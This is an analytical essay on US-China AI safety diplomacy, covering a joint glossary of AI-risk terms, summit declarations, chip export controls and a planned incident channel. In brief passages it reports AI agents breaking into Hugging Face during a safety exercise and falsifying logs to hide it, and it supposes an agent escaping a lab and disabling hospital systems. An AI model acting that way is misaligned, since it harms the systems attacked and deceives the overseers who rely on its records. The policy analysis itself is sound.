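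Officials also need evidence to decide which risk to deal with first and to tell whether a measure has worked. Suppose two countries introduce the same test for new AI models, and in each the test prevents five accidents a year. Country A counts only the cases in which engineers couldn't stop the system, and its total falls from 10 to 5. Country B counts every case in which a system departed from its instructions, and its total falls from 200 to 195. A concludes that the test halved the problem, while B concludes that it reduced it by 2.5 per cent. They would probably disagree about whether to spend more on testing, even though neither had made a mistake.

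Real measurements have a similar problem. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites US government research that found one DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, methods of getting round a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

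A Chinese official could dismiss the American figures as a government's attempt to discredit a competitor's product, and an American could be just as suspicious of tests from Shanghai. Neither side can easily combine the two sets of results into one ranking of risks. The figures would be harder to dismiss if scientists from both countries had designed the tests together.

### Who holds the view

Christina Knight and Scott Singer are the clearest American advocates of this view. They want the two countries to work with leading scientists and laboratories towards "a shared understanding of AI risks", starting with a few severe dangers that plainly threaten both. They accept that law and culture will affect what each country counts as a risk, so they don't ask for a complete set of common definitions. They would also bring in researchers who are close to government but outside it, partly to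 give officials a common vocabulary.

Knight and Singer concede that a shared understanding won't prevent harm by itself, and that the two countries must also cooperate on tests and safeguards. To protect secrets, they propose that the two sides discuss how to look for dangers without revealing exactly what they find. This is sensible, but it limits their shared understanding of the evidence. If neither country shares its results, each will learn how the other tests its models but not how dangerous those models are.

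Their main precedent is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. After an international outcry from scientists, the Chinese government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer say that many of China's rules now match European and North American ones, "at least on paper".

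The case shows that China will adopt a foreign safety standard when it sees a reason to. It is less clear that shared understanding came first, because a scandal moved the Chinese government to act. China also gave up nothing that a rival might exploit, so a limit on its most capable AI models would be a much harder test.

MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings proposal does not include bargaining, but they agree with Knight and Singer that a shared understanding of risk should be one of the two main topics of the talks, so the two views are closer in practice than they look.

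Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) says the lack of a unified terminology hampers serious exchanges between countries. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* says that in many US-China meetings "AI" means nothing specific and can cover anything from self-driving cars to a "robot apocalypse". It recommends that officials pick particular problems and leave "AI" as an umbrella term.

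These people disagree about how much the two sides need to clarify before making promises, and for which promises. None of them says that governments must agree on every definition before they promise anything.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary

The most useful evidence comes from a Track 2 dialogue that CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run since October 2019. Several participants described it in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. Xiao recalled that the idea came up after an AI session at a July 2019 forum, when the Brookings side approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, was worried that each country would build military AI because the other was building it. He said that rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and then spread,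 and he hoped that rules on AI could do the same.

The teams had met nine times by February 2024 and 11 by January 2025. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years so that people could talk more freely.

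Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said the participants noticed early on that they had no shared definitions of key terms. This kept them from understanding precisely what the other side thought about critical questions. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said everybody agreed that AI risks needed managing, but people kept having to ask which risks they were talking about. Some of the dangers that worried them were ordinary cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse, and it wasn't obvious which ones were new.

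The two teams therefore set up a working group. According to Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the group reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six, among them lethality, autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction.

The experts set out what the relevant agencies of each government had already published and compared the results. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they didn't try to write one definition for each term because a merged definition would have been a "lowest common denominator". The American and Chinese lists are therefore two separate documents. China Daily called the result a "shared glossary", which could suggest that the experts had agreed on common meanings.

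The first lists, published in August 2024, were mostly about weapons. In February 2025 the teams turned to AI risk. They proposed 20 terms, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A later Chinese paper, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), deals with a single term, "loss of control". Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote it, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI, so he had to construct one.

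| "Loss of control" | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "A context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system" | A system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or humans cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" |
| What the entry adds | Possible causes include a system's misalignment and its ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself | Examples include an agent that leaves its set path, with unpredictable physical effects, and extremists who learn from a model how to make weapons of mass destruction |

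The Chinese definition is much wider than the American one, although they look alike. If an AI agent deletes the wrong files and an engineer shuts it down ten seconds later, Li's definition covers the incident because nobody intended what the system did, but the American definition probably doesn't because a human could still direct the system. The example of the extremists matters even more, since most American specialists would call that misuse. If the two governments agreed to discuss loss of control this year and misuse the next, they could arrive at the first meeting with different agendas.

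Li also borrows two legal tests that apply when a state backs an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays for or equips the group and helps organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the act in question. Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI systems. By that analogy, a company that built and ran a misbehaving agent might have had overall control of it without effective control of the particular break-in. The American entry has no equivalent distinction, which would matter if two governments were arguing over who was to blame for an incident.

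The comparison supports the view that terms matter, because negotiators who read only their own side's definition would have had no reason to suspect that the other side's was different. It doesn't show that the two sides need a single definition. Once they know about the difference, they can word a text to avoid the problem, for instance by naming the events they mean. Dong said the point of the exercise was "understanding why we define things differently", which is much easier than agreeing on a definition.

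A glossary can also introduce confusion. The English version of Li's paper describes extremists learning to make weapons "without insufficient management" of AI, which is the opposite of the meaning of the Chinese original. The American list defines existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. But American researchers who write about existential risk usually mean human extinction or something equally final, so a Chinese official who relied on the list would misunderstand many of them.

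### What the experts agreed on without it

The dialogue's best-known result is the principle of human control in Biden and Xi's nuclear statement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, credited the glossary for this result. The dates don't fit that well, because the experts reported their common understanding on nuclear weapons in the spring of 2024, some months before they published any definitions. The glossary project may have helped them reach that understanding, but they evidently didn't have to finish the project first. Kahl and Forrest also offer no proof that the leaders made their statement because of the dialogue.

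The two lists also differ on what "human control" would require in other weapons. In the American list, "meaningful human control" means that operators make informed decisions, know enough about the target to judge whether the strike is lawful, and have proper training on a properly tested weapon. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term. They take it to mean that a human confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. An American officer who approved an attack on a whole group of targets beforehand, on good information, might therefore meet the American standard but not the Chinese one. The principle that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions, could refer to either standard.

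Meserole thought some of the most valuable documents were memos from the early rounds, in which each side wrote down its understanding of how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead, it has a reason to cut corners too. The memos made that belief harder to defend. Meserole is judging his own project, but the reasoning is good, and it supports the part of the view about evidence. The two teams exchanged what they knew about failures years before they published a glossary.

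War games were another way to avoid the problem of definitions. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about military AI accidents that could have happened to either country, and never said which country was which. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Schneider found the choice of scenarios informative because each team proposed the dangers it worried about most.

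Some disagreements remained. Ryan Hass, who chaired the webinar, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, would come soon, or at all. Dong attributed this to philosophy, saying that Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as an endless process of learning from experience, while Western traditions make it easier to imagine a finished general intelligence.

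That is hard to test, and it can't explain why Western researchers disagree among themselves. Lu Chuanying, another member of the Chinese team, points out in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the West's best-known AI scientists, disagree about whether large models can lead to AGI. Better definitions wouldn't settle that dispute, because each man knows what the other means but expects something different to happen.

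### Texts that people wrote together

Governments and scientists have nonetheless produced joint texts about AI risk, and the way they wrote each one affected how much they could agree on.

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023. Officials from 28 countries and the European Union negotiated it, and China-US Focus notes that both China and the United States signed. The governments said that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks. On paper, then, China and the United States have both accepted a version of this view. But the signatories didn't make safety policy wait for that understanding. In the same passage, they planned policies for their own countries and accepted that these might differ. The declaration set no deadlines,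 which no doubt made it easier to sign.

The main attempt to provide shared evidence is the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley commissioned. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in summarising research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the project, doesn't need his contributors to agree, because the report can describe their disagreements. For example, it describes a wide range of expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI and doesn't settle on one estimate. This lets people with opposed views work on the same document, but a government still has to decide for itself which risk to tackle first.

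The report has less standing with governments than its length and list of contributors suggest. Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated someone to its advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content. A Chinese nominee's comments on a draft don't commit Beijing to the report's findings. Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, though it had backed the first a year earlier.

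So Washington and Beijing have no assessment of AI risk that both currently support. Officials can still use the report's categories, even if their government never endorsed it. Xiao bases her proposed agenda for the US-China talks on the report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the effect of AI on jobs.

The Paris summit of February 2025 counts against the view that shared evidence leads to shared commitments. Governments had no joint scientific report when they met at Bletchley. In Paris they had the first edition of one, which both the United States and China had supported, yet they agreed on less. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance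 and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, which explains the American refusal better than any scientific finding about AI since Bletchley.

The United Nations has since set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. Their first report informed a meeting in Geneva in the summer of 2026, to which the UN invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). American officials may distrust the panel's findings simply because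 they come from the UN, so even excellent scientific work might not give the United States and China a shared picture of the evidence.

Scientists have found it easier to agree when they keep to research. In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from American AI companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore. The organisers had circulated a draft, which they revised using written comments and the discussions. The resulting Singapore Consensus sets priorities for research into assessing the risks of AI, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. People can agree that a danger deserves study without agreeing on how serious it is. A researcher who expects AI systems to deceive their makers and one who thinks the fear is overblown both have a reason to want a good test for deception. But if two governments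 adopted all of these priorities, they would be agreeing only to do the research, and each could still decide for itself how to act on the results.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone beyond research questions to red lines. A small group of invited scientists meet for a few days and sign a statement in their own names. The signatories in Beijing in March 2024 included Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. They said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

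Scientists from rival countries agreed on these strong statements without a common glossary, partly because they weren't committing any government and partly because they relied on vague words such as "substantially" and "serious". In July 2026, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Whether that crossed the scientists' red line on cyberattacks depends on how much loss counts as serious, which they hadn't specified. Two governments that had adopted the red line would have needed an answer within hours.

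### Whether the definitions would ever be ready

The main objection to this view is that the parties might wait forever. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams were willing partners with no treaty at stake, yet nearly five years passed between their first meeting and their first published lists. The technology changed a great deal in that time. The American list still has no entry for "AI agent" or "AI incident", although the two governments have now agreed to open a channel for AI incidents.

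Xiao was encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after, by her account, ten years of difficult discussions. If rivals could do that for nuclear weapons, she thought, China and the United States could do it for AI. But the precedent also supports the opposing view, that parties can make commitments before they agree on terms. All five powers had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1992, so they had been bound by it for years before they began the glossary. The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state", because the obligations depend on which countries count as one, but it doesn't define a nuclear weapon.

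Waiting for shared definitions would also suit a government that didn't want to commit itself, because it could keep asking for one more definition and nobody could prove that it was stalling. Some definitions will never be purely technical. If Chinese officials want harmful political content on the list of AI risks and American officials don't, another year of work on the wording won't resolve the disagreement.

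Dong herself has come to doubt that everybody should share one account of the danger. *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?") describes a series of conferences where experts name shared risks and sign declarations, but fierce competition resumes as soon as the panels end. The version in China Daily (2025) ends by arguing that competition to define AI risk is a "necessary evolution", in which countries try different forms of governance and learn from one another. That may work for risks that build up slowly, but it is less reassuring for an accident that two nuclear powers have to interpret within hours.

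Supporters of shared terms can reply that talks can begin before a glossary is complete. The American list is a "living document", and the experts kept meeting while they added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The two governments have already shown that they can work this way. In September they agreed on a dialogue and a channel without agreeing on what to call the technology, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that all parties could "seek consensus in light of the latest situation", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

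This reply is convincing if officials define each term before making a promise that depends on it. Talks can start with no agreed terms, but an incident channel needs a few and a ban would need many more. Agreeing on terms first therefore matters more within each agreement than across the whole relationship.

Who attends the official talks also matters. The experts published their first account of the glossary project in spring 2024, just before the official talks in Geneva, and hoped the two sets of meetings would inform each other. Knight and Singer think the Geneva meeting failed because the American government sent technical experts while the Chinese government sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Even with shared terms, the Chinese diplomats might still have wanted to discuss chips.

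## The view that rivalry, not differing ideas of risk, is the obstacle

Some people think safety cooperation between the US and China would fail even if their officials agreed on every definition and on the probability of every kind of accident, because each government would still ask what the other stood to gain from it. Chinese officials and scholars who take this view usually point to American limits on chip sales. They argue that a government can't credibly ask for help with safety while it holds back its partner's AI industry. American sceptics point to China's wish to catch up, and expect Beijing to use any talks to do so.

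### Why Chinese officials bring up chips

The Chinese argument is a form of linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on movement on another. Linkage can be a simple bargaining tactic, but here it also reflects a real problem of trust. An American official who asks what went wrong with a Chinese model is asking for information that could hurt a Chinese company. The Chinese official knows that the American government is trying to deny that company the chips it needs, and may reasonably wonder how that government would use the information.

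Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI*, put the argument fairly mildly. Both worked at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and they wrote six months after the official talks in Geneva. They said Washington hoped to separate the AI dialogue from its wider technology policy, and called it "contradictory" to hold a dialogue "while simultaneously engaging in suppression". They thought American policy was "significantly dampening" China's willingness to cooperate on AI.

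They thought a dialogue could steady the relationship even while the restrictions stayed in place, and they didn't conclude that China should refuse to talk. They suggested that Track 2 experts meet before each official round to agree on its goals, which might keep the meeting from being mostly about chips. They listed differing assessments of AI risk as a separate difficulty, so even these advocates of the linkage argument don't treat rivalry as the only obstacle.

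Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, described the same suspicion to the Los Angeles Times. He said Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". The Biden administration helped to cause that suspicion by imposing sweeping chip controls in 2022.

A proposed limit on AI could look like a trap even to people who agree about the danger, because it could preserve or erase one country's lead. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, estimated in May 2026 that China was eight months behind. If both countries stopped developing more powerful models on the same day, the United States would keep that lead for as long as the pause lasted. If they agreed on a ceiling that neither had yet reached, American companies would get there first and then wait while Chinese companies caught up.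 Beijing therefore has reason to distrust a pause and Washington a ceiling, and shared evidence about AI accidents would not settle how to divide the advantage.

This is a strong argument about limits, but Sullivan gave a second reason for the failure in Geneva. He said the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans that artificial general intelligence was coming, and so found warnings about loss of control "a bit abstract". The two explanations are hard to separate, because an official who thinks a danger is imaginary will naturally look for another motive in the people who keep raising it.

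Later events suggest that ideas of risk matter too. The chip controls were still in place in May 2026, but the two governments were again discussing an emergency channel. The Los Angeles Times attributed this to both governments' alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. If rivalry were the only obstacle, alarm about a model shouldn't have made much difference. However, the two countries had also reached a trade truce in late 2025, so relations had improved at about the same time as their worries about AI grew.

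### Whether the threat would work

China seems unlikely to win any relief from chip controls by threatening to leave the safety talks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident channel is worth $0.5 billion a year to the United States, and that American officials value their chip controls at $20 billion a year. They would not give up the controls to keep the channel.

Leaving the channel would cost China only $0.1 billion, so leaving is a cheap way to protest. Linking the safety channel to chip policy could therefore destroy the channel, even though it has almost no chance of changing the policy.

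Some Americans want to rule out this bargain. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), accepts that scepticism about the talks is fair and says Washington should reject any deal that exchanges chips for safety commitments. The Brookings paper also argues for keeping export controls out of the negotiations. This would prevent officials from trading chips for safety promises, but the Chinese side could still resent the controls.

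### The chip rule of November 2026

On 20 September Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese negotiators in Manhattan that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Within a week China had agreed to the channel, apparently without getting anything on chips in return. This counts against the strictest version of linkage, in which Beijing refuses all safety cooperation until the US lifts the controls.

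The Commerce Department then tightened the controls on 16 November with a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings. It also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk of diversion.

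The stakes for China were large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast made before the rule by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It projected that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Under the rule, Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States, and there are exceptions for systems that recommend content to users. Its effect also depends heavily on how strictly American officials enforce it.

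Beijing reacted the next day. The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", but also asked for a return to consultation. Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in these statements.

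On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and talked about AI anyway. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on it. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. When a reporter in Shenzhen asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

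Bessent defended combining safety talks with chip limits. He said the understanding on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, reached a similar conclusion. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he says the United States appears to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage.

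The meeting shows that a new chip restriction doesn't automatically stop the two leaders from talking about AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can do anything together. Sun and Zhang had warned that chip controls would make China less willing to achieve results, and a friendly conversation that produced no definitions or joint text is roughly what we would expect if they were right. The meeting also covered a lot of other business, so Xi had good reasons to attend whatever he thought of the AI talks.

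Beijing also showed restraint the following week. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. China could have responded to the November rule by letting the ban come back into force on 27 November. The rule had strained a tacit bargain in which China supplied critical minerals and Washington held off on new technology restrictions.

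In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says China is keeping the chip dispute apart from the trade truce for now, but retains a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, says China is "having some patience" while it waits to see what the United States will do. Their comments suggest that Beijing has postponed its response, and that its main weapon in a chip dispute is minerals, which would hurt American companies far more than a cancelled meeting on AI safety would.

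### The AI dialogue inside the trade talks

The setting of the first China-US AI dialogue is another reason to be careful about the November evidence. The Chinese commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had held it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue took place during the eighth round of those consultations, which also covered tariffs and investment.

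Bessent and Greer negotiated for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang negotiated for China. If China suspended the trade talks over chips, the AI dialogue would lose its meetings and its senior officials at the same time, even if nobody had decided that AI safety no longer mattered.

Bessent's position makes this worse. He leads the American side of the dialogue, and his Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese official angry about the rule would have to raise both the complaint and the safety questions with Bessent. Even if he promises that chips are not on the agenda, his counterparts will remember who drafted the restrictions.

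The arrangement also has advantages. The trade officials meet often and have direct access to their leaders, and both governments would lose a lot if they stopped talking. A separate AI dialogue could be easier to cancel because fewer people would miss it. *MAD problem* gives a precedent from 2022, when China broke off climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. China did this even though the talks had their own envoys and dealt with a danger that both countries recognised. The talks resumed a few months later.

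An incident channel could be less vulnerable to rivalry than the dialogue if it had its own staff and didn't depend on the trade meetings. Its engineers could answer calls without a tariff deal, but their ministers would still have to let them.

### The American sceptics

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the fullest American case that rivalry is the obstacle. He grants that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that it therefore sees safety talks as a way to get access to the technology it needs.

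McGuire supports this partly with the record of arms control. Strategists in China's military have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers try to keep their lead, and they think Soviet concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union. He also says that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first serious agreements. He concludes that China is very unlikely to accept real limits on its AI, that nobody could verify such limits, and that China would probably break them.

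Other Americans share parts of this view:

- Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Chinese officials are as uninterested in artificial general intelligence as they claim. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and then wins concessions for it.
- Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft.
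- Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, suggests that Chinese expressions of concern about AI safety are a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". If he is right, talks give China a stage and a share of the credit for being responsible.

Some sceptics still support dialogue. McGuire favours talks that stick to safety and leave out export controls, and he concedes that they could build relationships and prepare for serious negotiations later. VOA reports that after the September summit he went a little further, saying talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Remler asks only for "clear-eyed expectations".

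McGuire proposes "maximum pressure", in which Washington would close the gaps in its chip controls so that the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that if China were that far behind, it would see American AI as a grave threat to its security and would accept a deal that put even modest limits on American AI. He thinks China would also be more likely to keep its promises, because it would fear that the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating.

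This keeps chips off the agenda, but it is still linkage, because McGuire wants to use chip controls to get a safety agreement. He doesn't explain how a better model would find a secret Chinese training run, which is a large gap because he says agreements are impossible to verify today. The United States would also have less reason to accept limits on itself with a two-year lead than it has now.

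The same history can also support the opposite advice. McGuire wants a wider gap, but China Books Review's *Before parity* uses the nuclear arms race to argue that credible talks on controlling AI won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 doesn't settle the disagreement, because the Soviet Union then had far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States but could already destroy American cities.

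The November rule closed two of the gaps McGuire had complained about, remote access and smuggling through third countries, so it may partly test his plan. He would expect the pressure to eventually make China more willing to negotiate, while Sun and Zhang would expect it to make China less willing. China may instead buy less from America. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that Beijing's priority was to wean the country off the United States within two to three years. If Beijing succeeds, chip controls will be much less useful for putting pressure on it.

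### Asking for restraint and passing on warnings

Most of the sceptics' arguments are about talks that ask one side to hold back. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the official dialogue to discuss exactly that. An agreement to slow down the most advanced AI would require each government to know that the other had slowed down, and a government that cheated could gain a lead. McGuire's worries about verification apply fully here. They might also apply to Trump's "joint guardrails", depending on what those turn out to be.

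A warning is different because the country that receives it can test it without sending inspectors or giving up any ability of its own. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and shuts down a hospital's computers in Ohio. The American government can already see that the hospital is in trouble. If Beijing calls to say that the agent is loose and explains how to block it, American engineers can try the advice and find out within minutes whether it works.

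A warning line also does little to help the side that is behind. In November, American officials tightened the chip rule three days before a summit at which they hoped to advance the AI dialogue. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that Trump often takes or threatens such action ahead of meetings with Beijing. This pattern weakens the fear that talks buy time, which assumes that Washington will hold off on new controls to protect the talks.

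The worry about leaks is harder to dismiss, though how much a report reveals depends on its subject. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions were high, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Blumenthal's fear of theft seems to apply more to joint research than to a telephone call. The sceptics themselves describe theft that doesn't require talks, such as chip smuggling and the copying of American models through mass queries.

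One weakness of a warning line is that the caller can lie. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could call and blame a runaway agent. The Americans wouldn't have to believe it, but they might hesitate for a few hours, which could help the attacker a lot. A government could also stay silent about accidents it thought the other side would never discover. An honest call would still help, but a sceptic could fairly say that the line would work best between governments that already trust each other and so need it least.

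The case for talking doesn't depend on trust. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* includes a reply to the sceptics that accepts much of what they say about Beijing's record and the difficulty of verification, but points out that the two countries still agreed on the 2024 nuclear statement. A warning line would require similarly little of both countries.

### What would count for or against this view

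The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses but the AI dialogue continues, or officials still answer the incident channel, that would be good evidence that the two governments can keep AI safety apart from their rivalry. If China cancels the next AI meeting and gives chips as the reason, the advocates of linkage will have been right about how the Chinese government behaves. We would learn little from an extension of the truce, since it wouldn't put the talks under strain.

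Silence on the channel would also be hard to interpret, because there might be nothing to report. The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a warning that went against the sender's own interests. If a Chinese official told Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model a week after a new round of chip controls, it would be hard to keep calling Beijing's interest in safety a performance. An American warning about an American model would be equally good evidence for Chinese scholars who suspect a trap.

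Another useful test would be a subject on which the two sides already agree about the risk, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. One contributor to ChinaFile sees a small but genuine chance that they could agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would make such weapons harder to build. If they can't agree even on that, rivalry will explain the failure much better than differing ideas of risk.

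Disagreements between friendly countries also test this view. The United States and France aren't rivals in the way the United States and China are, but they disagreed about how much to regulate AI, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement.

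## What the United States and China agreed between 2023 and 2026

Each of the three views has to explain why the United States and China got almost nothing out of official AI talks in 2024 but agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in 2026, even though they were still rivals with different ideas of AI risk.

### Woodside and Geneva

The two governments were interested in an AI hotline long before the incidents of 2026. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about a channel between the two capitals for AI emergencies and approved talks for the following year. The leaders didn't decide what would count as an emergency or which officials would handle one.

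The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs describes who sat on each side:

- **China:** The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the delegation. It brought officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.
- **United States:** The White House National Security Council and the State Department led together. Their team included Seth Center, the acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

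These lists show that both delegations were more mixed than Knight and Singer suggest when they explain Geneva's failure as American technical experts meeting Chinese diplomats. The State Department helped lead the American team, and China's team included officials from several bodies that regulate or promote technology. The clearer difference is in which diplomats took charge. China has an arms control department that negotiates on AI governance, but Beijing chose the department that manages relations with the United States. Officials from that department would naturally raise chip controls, one of China's main grievances against Washington.

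Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper doesn't say which side the four were on, but Daniel Remler, a participant it quotes by name, is American, so this account may be mostly the American version.

The Americans publicly called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But each government also published a complaint. Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that American envoys raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while Beijing protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

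According to Geopolitechs, the American complaint was probably about surveillance, disinformation and human rights. If so, the Americans used the word "misuse" to mean things the Chinese government itself did. By 2026 officials on both sides mostly used it to mean what terrorists and criminals might do, which is much easier for two governments to discuss.

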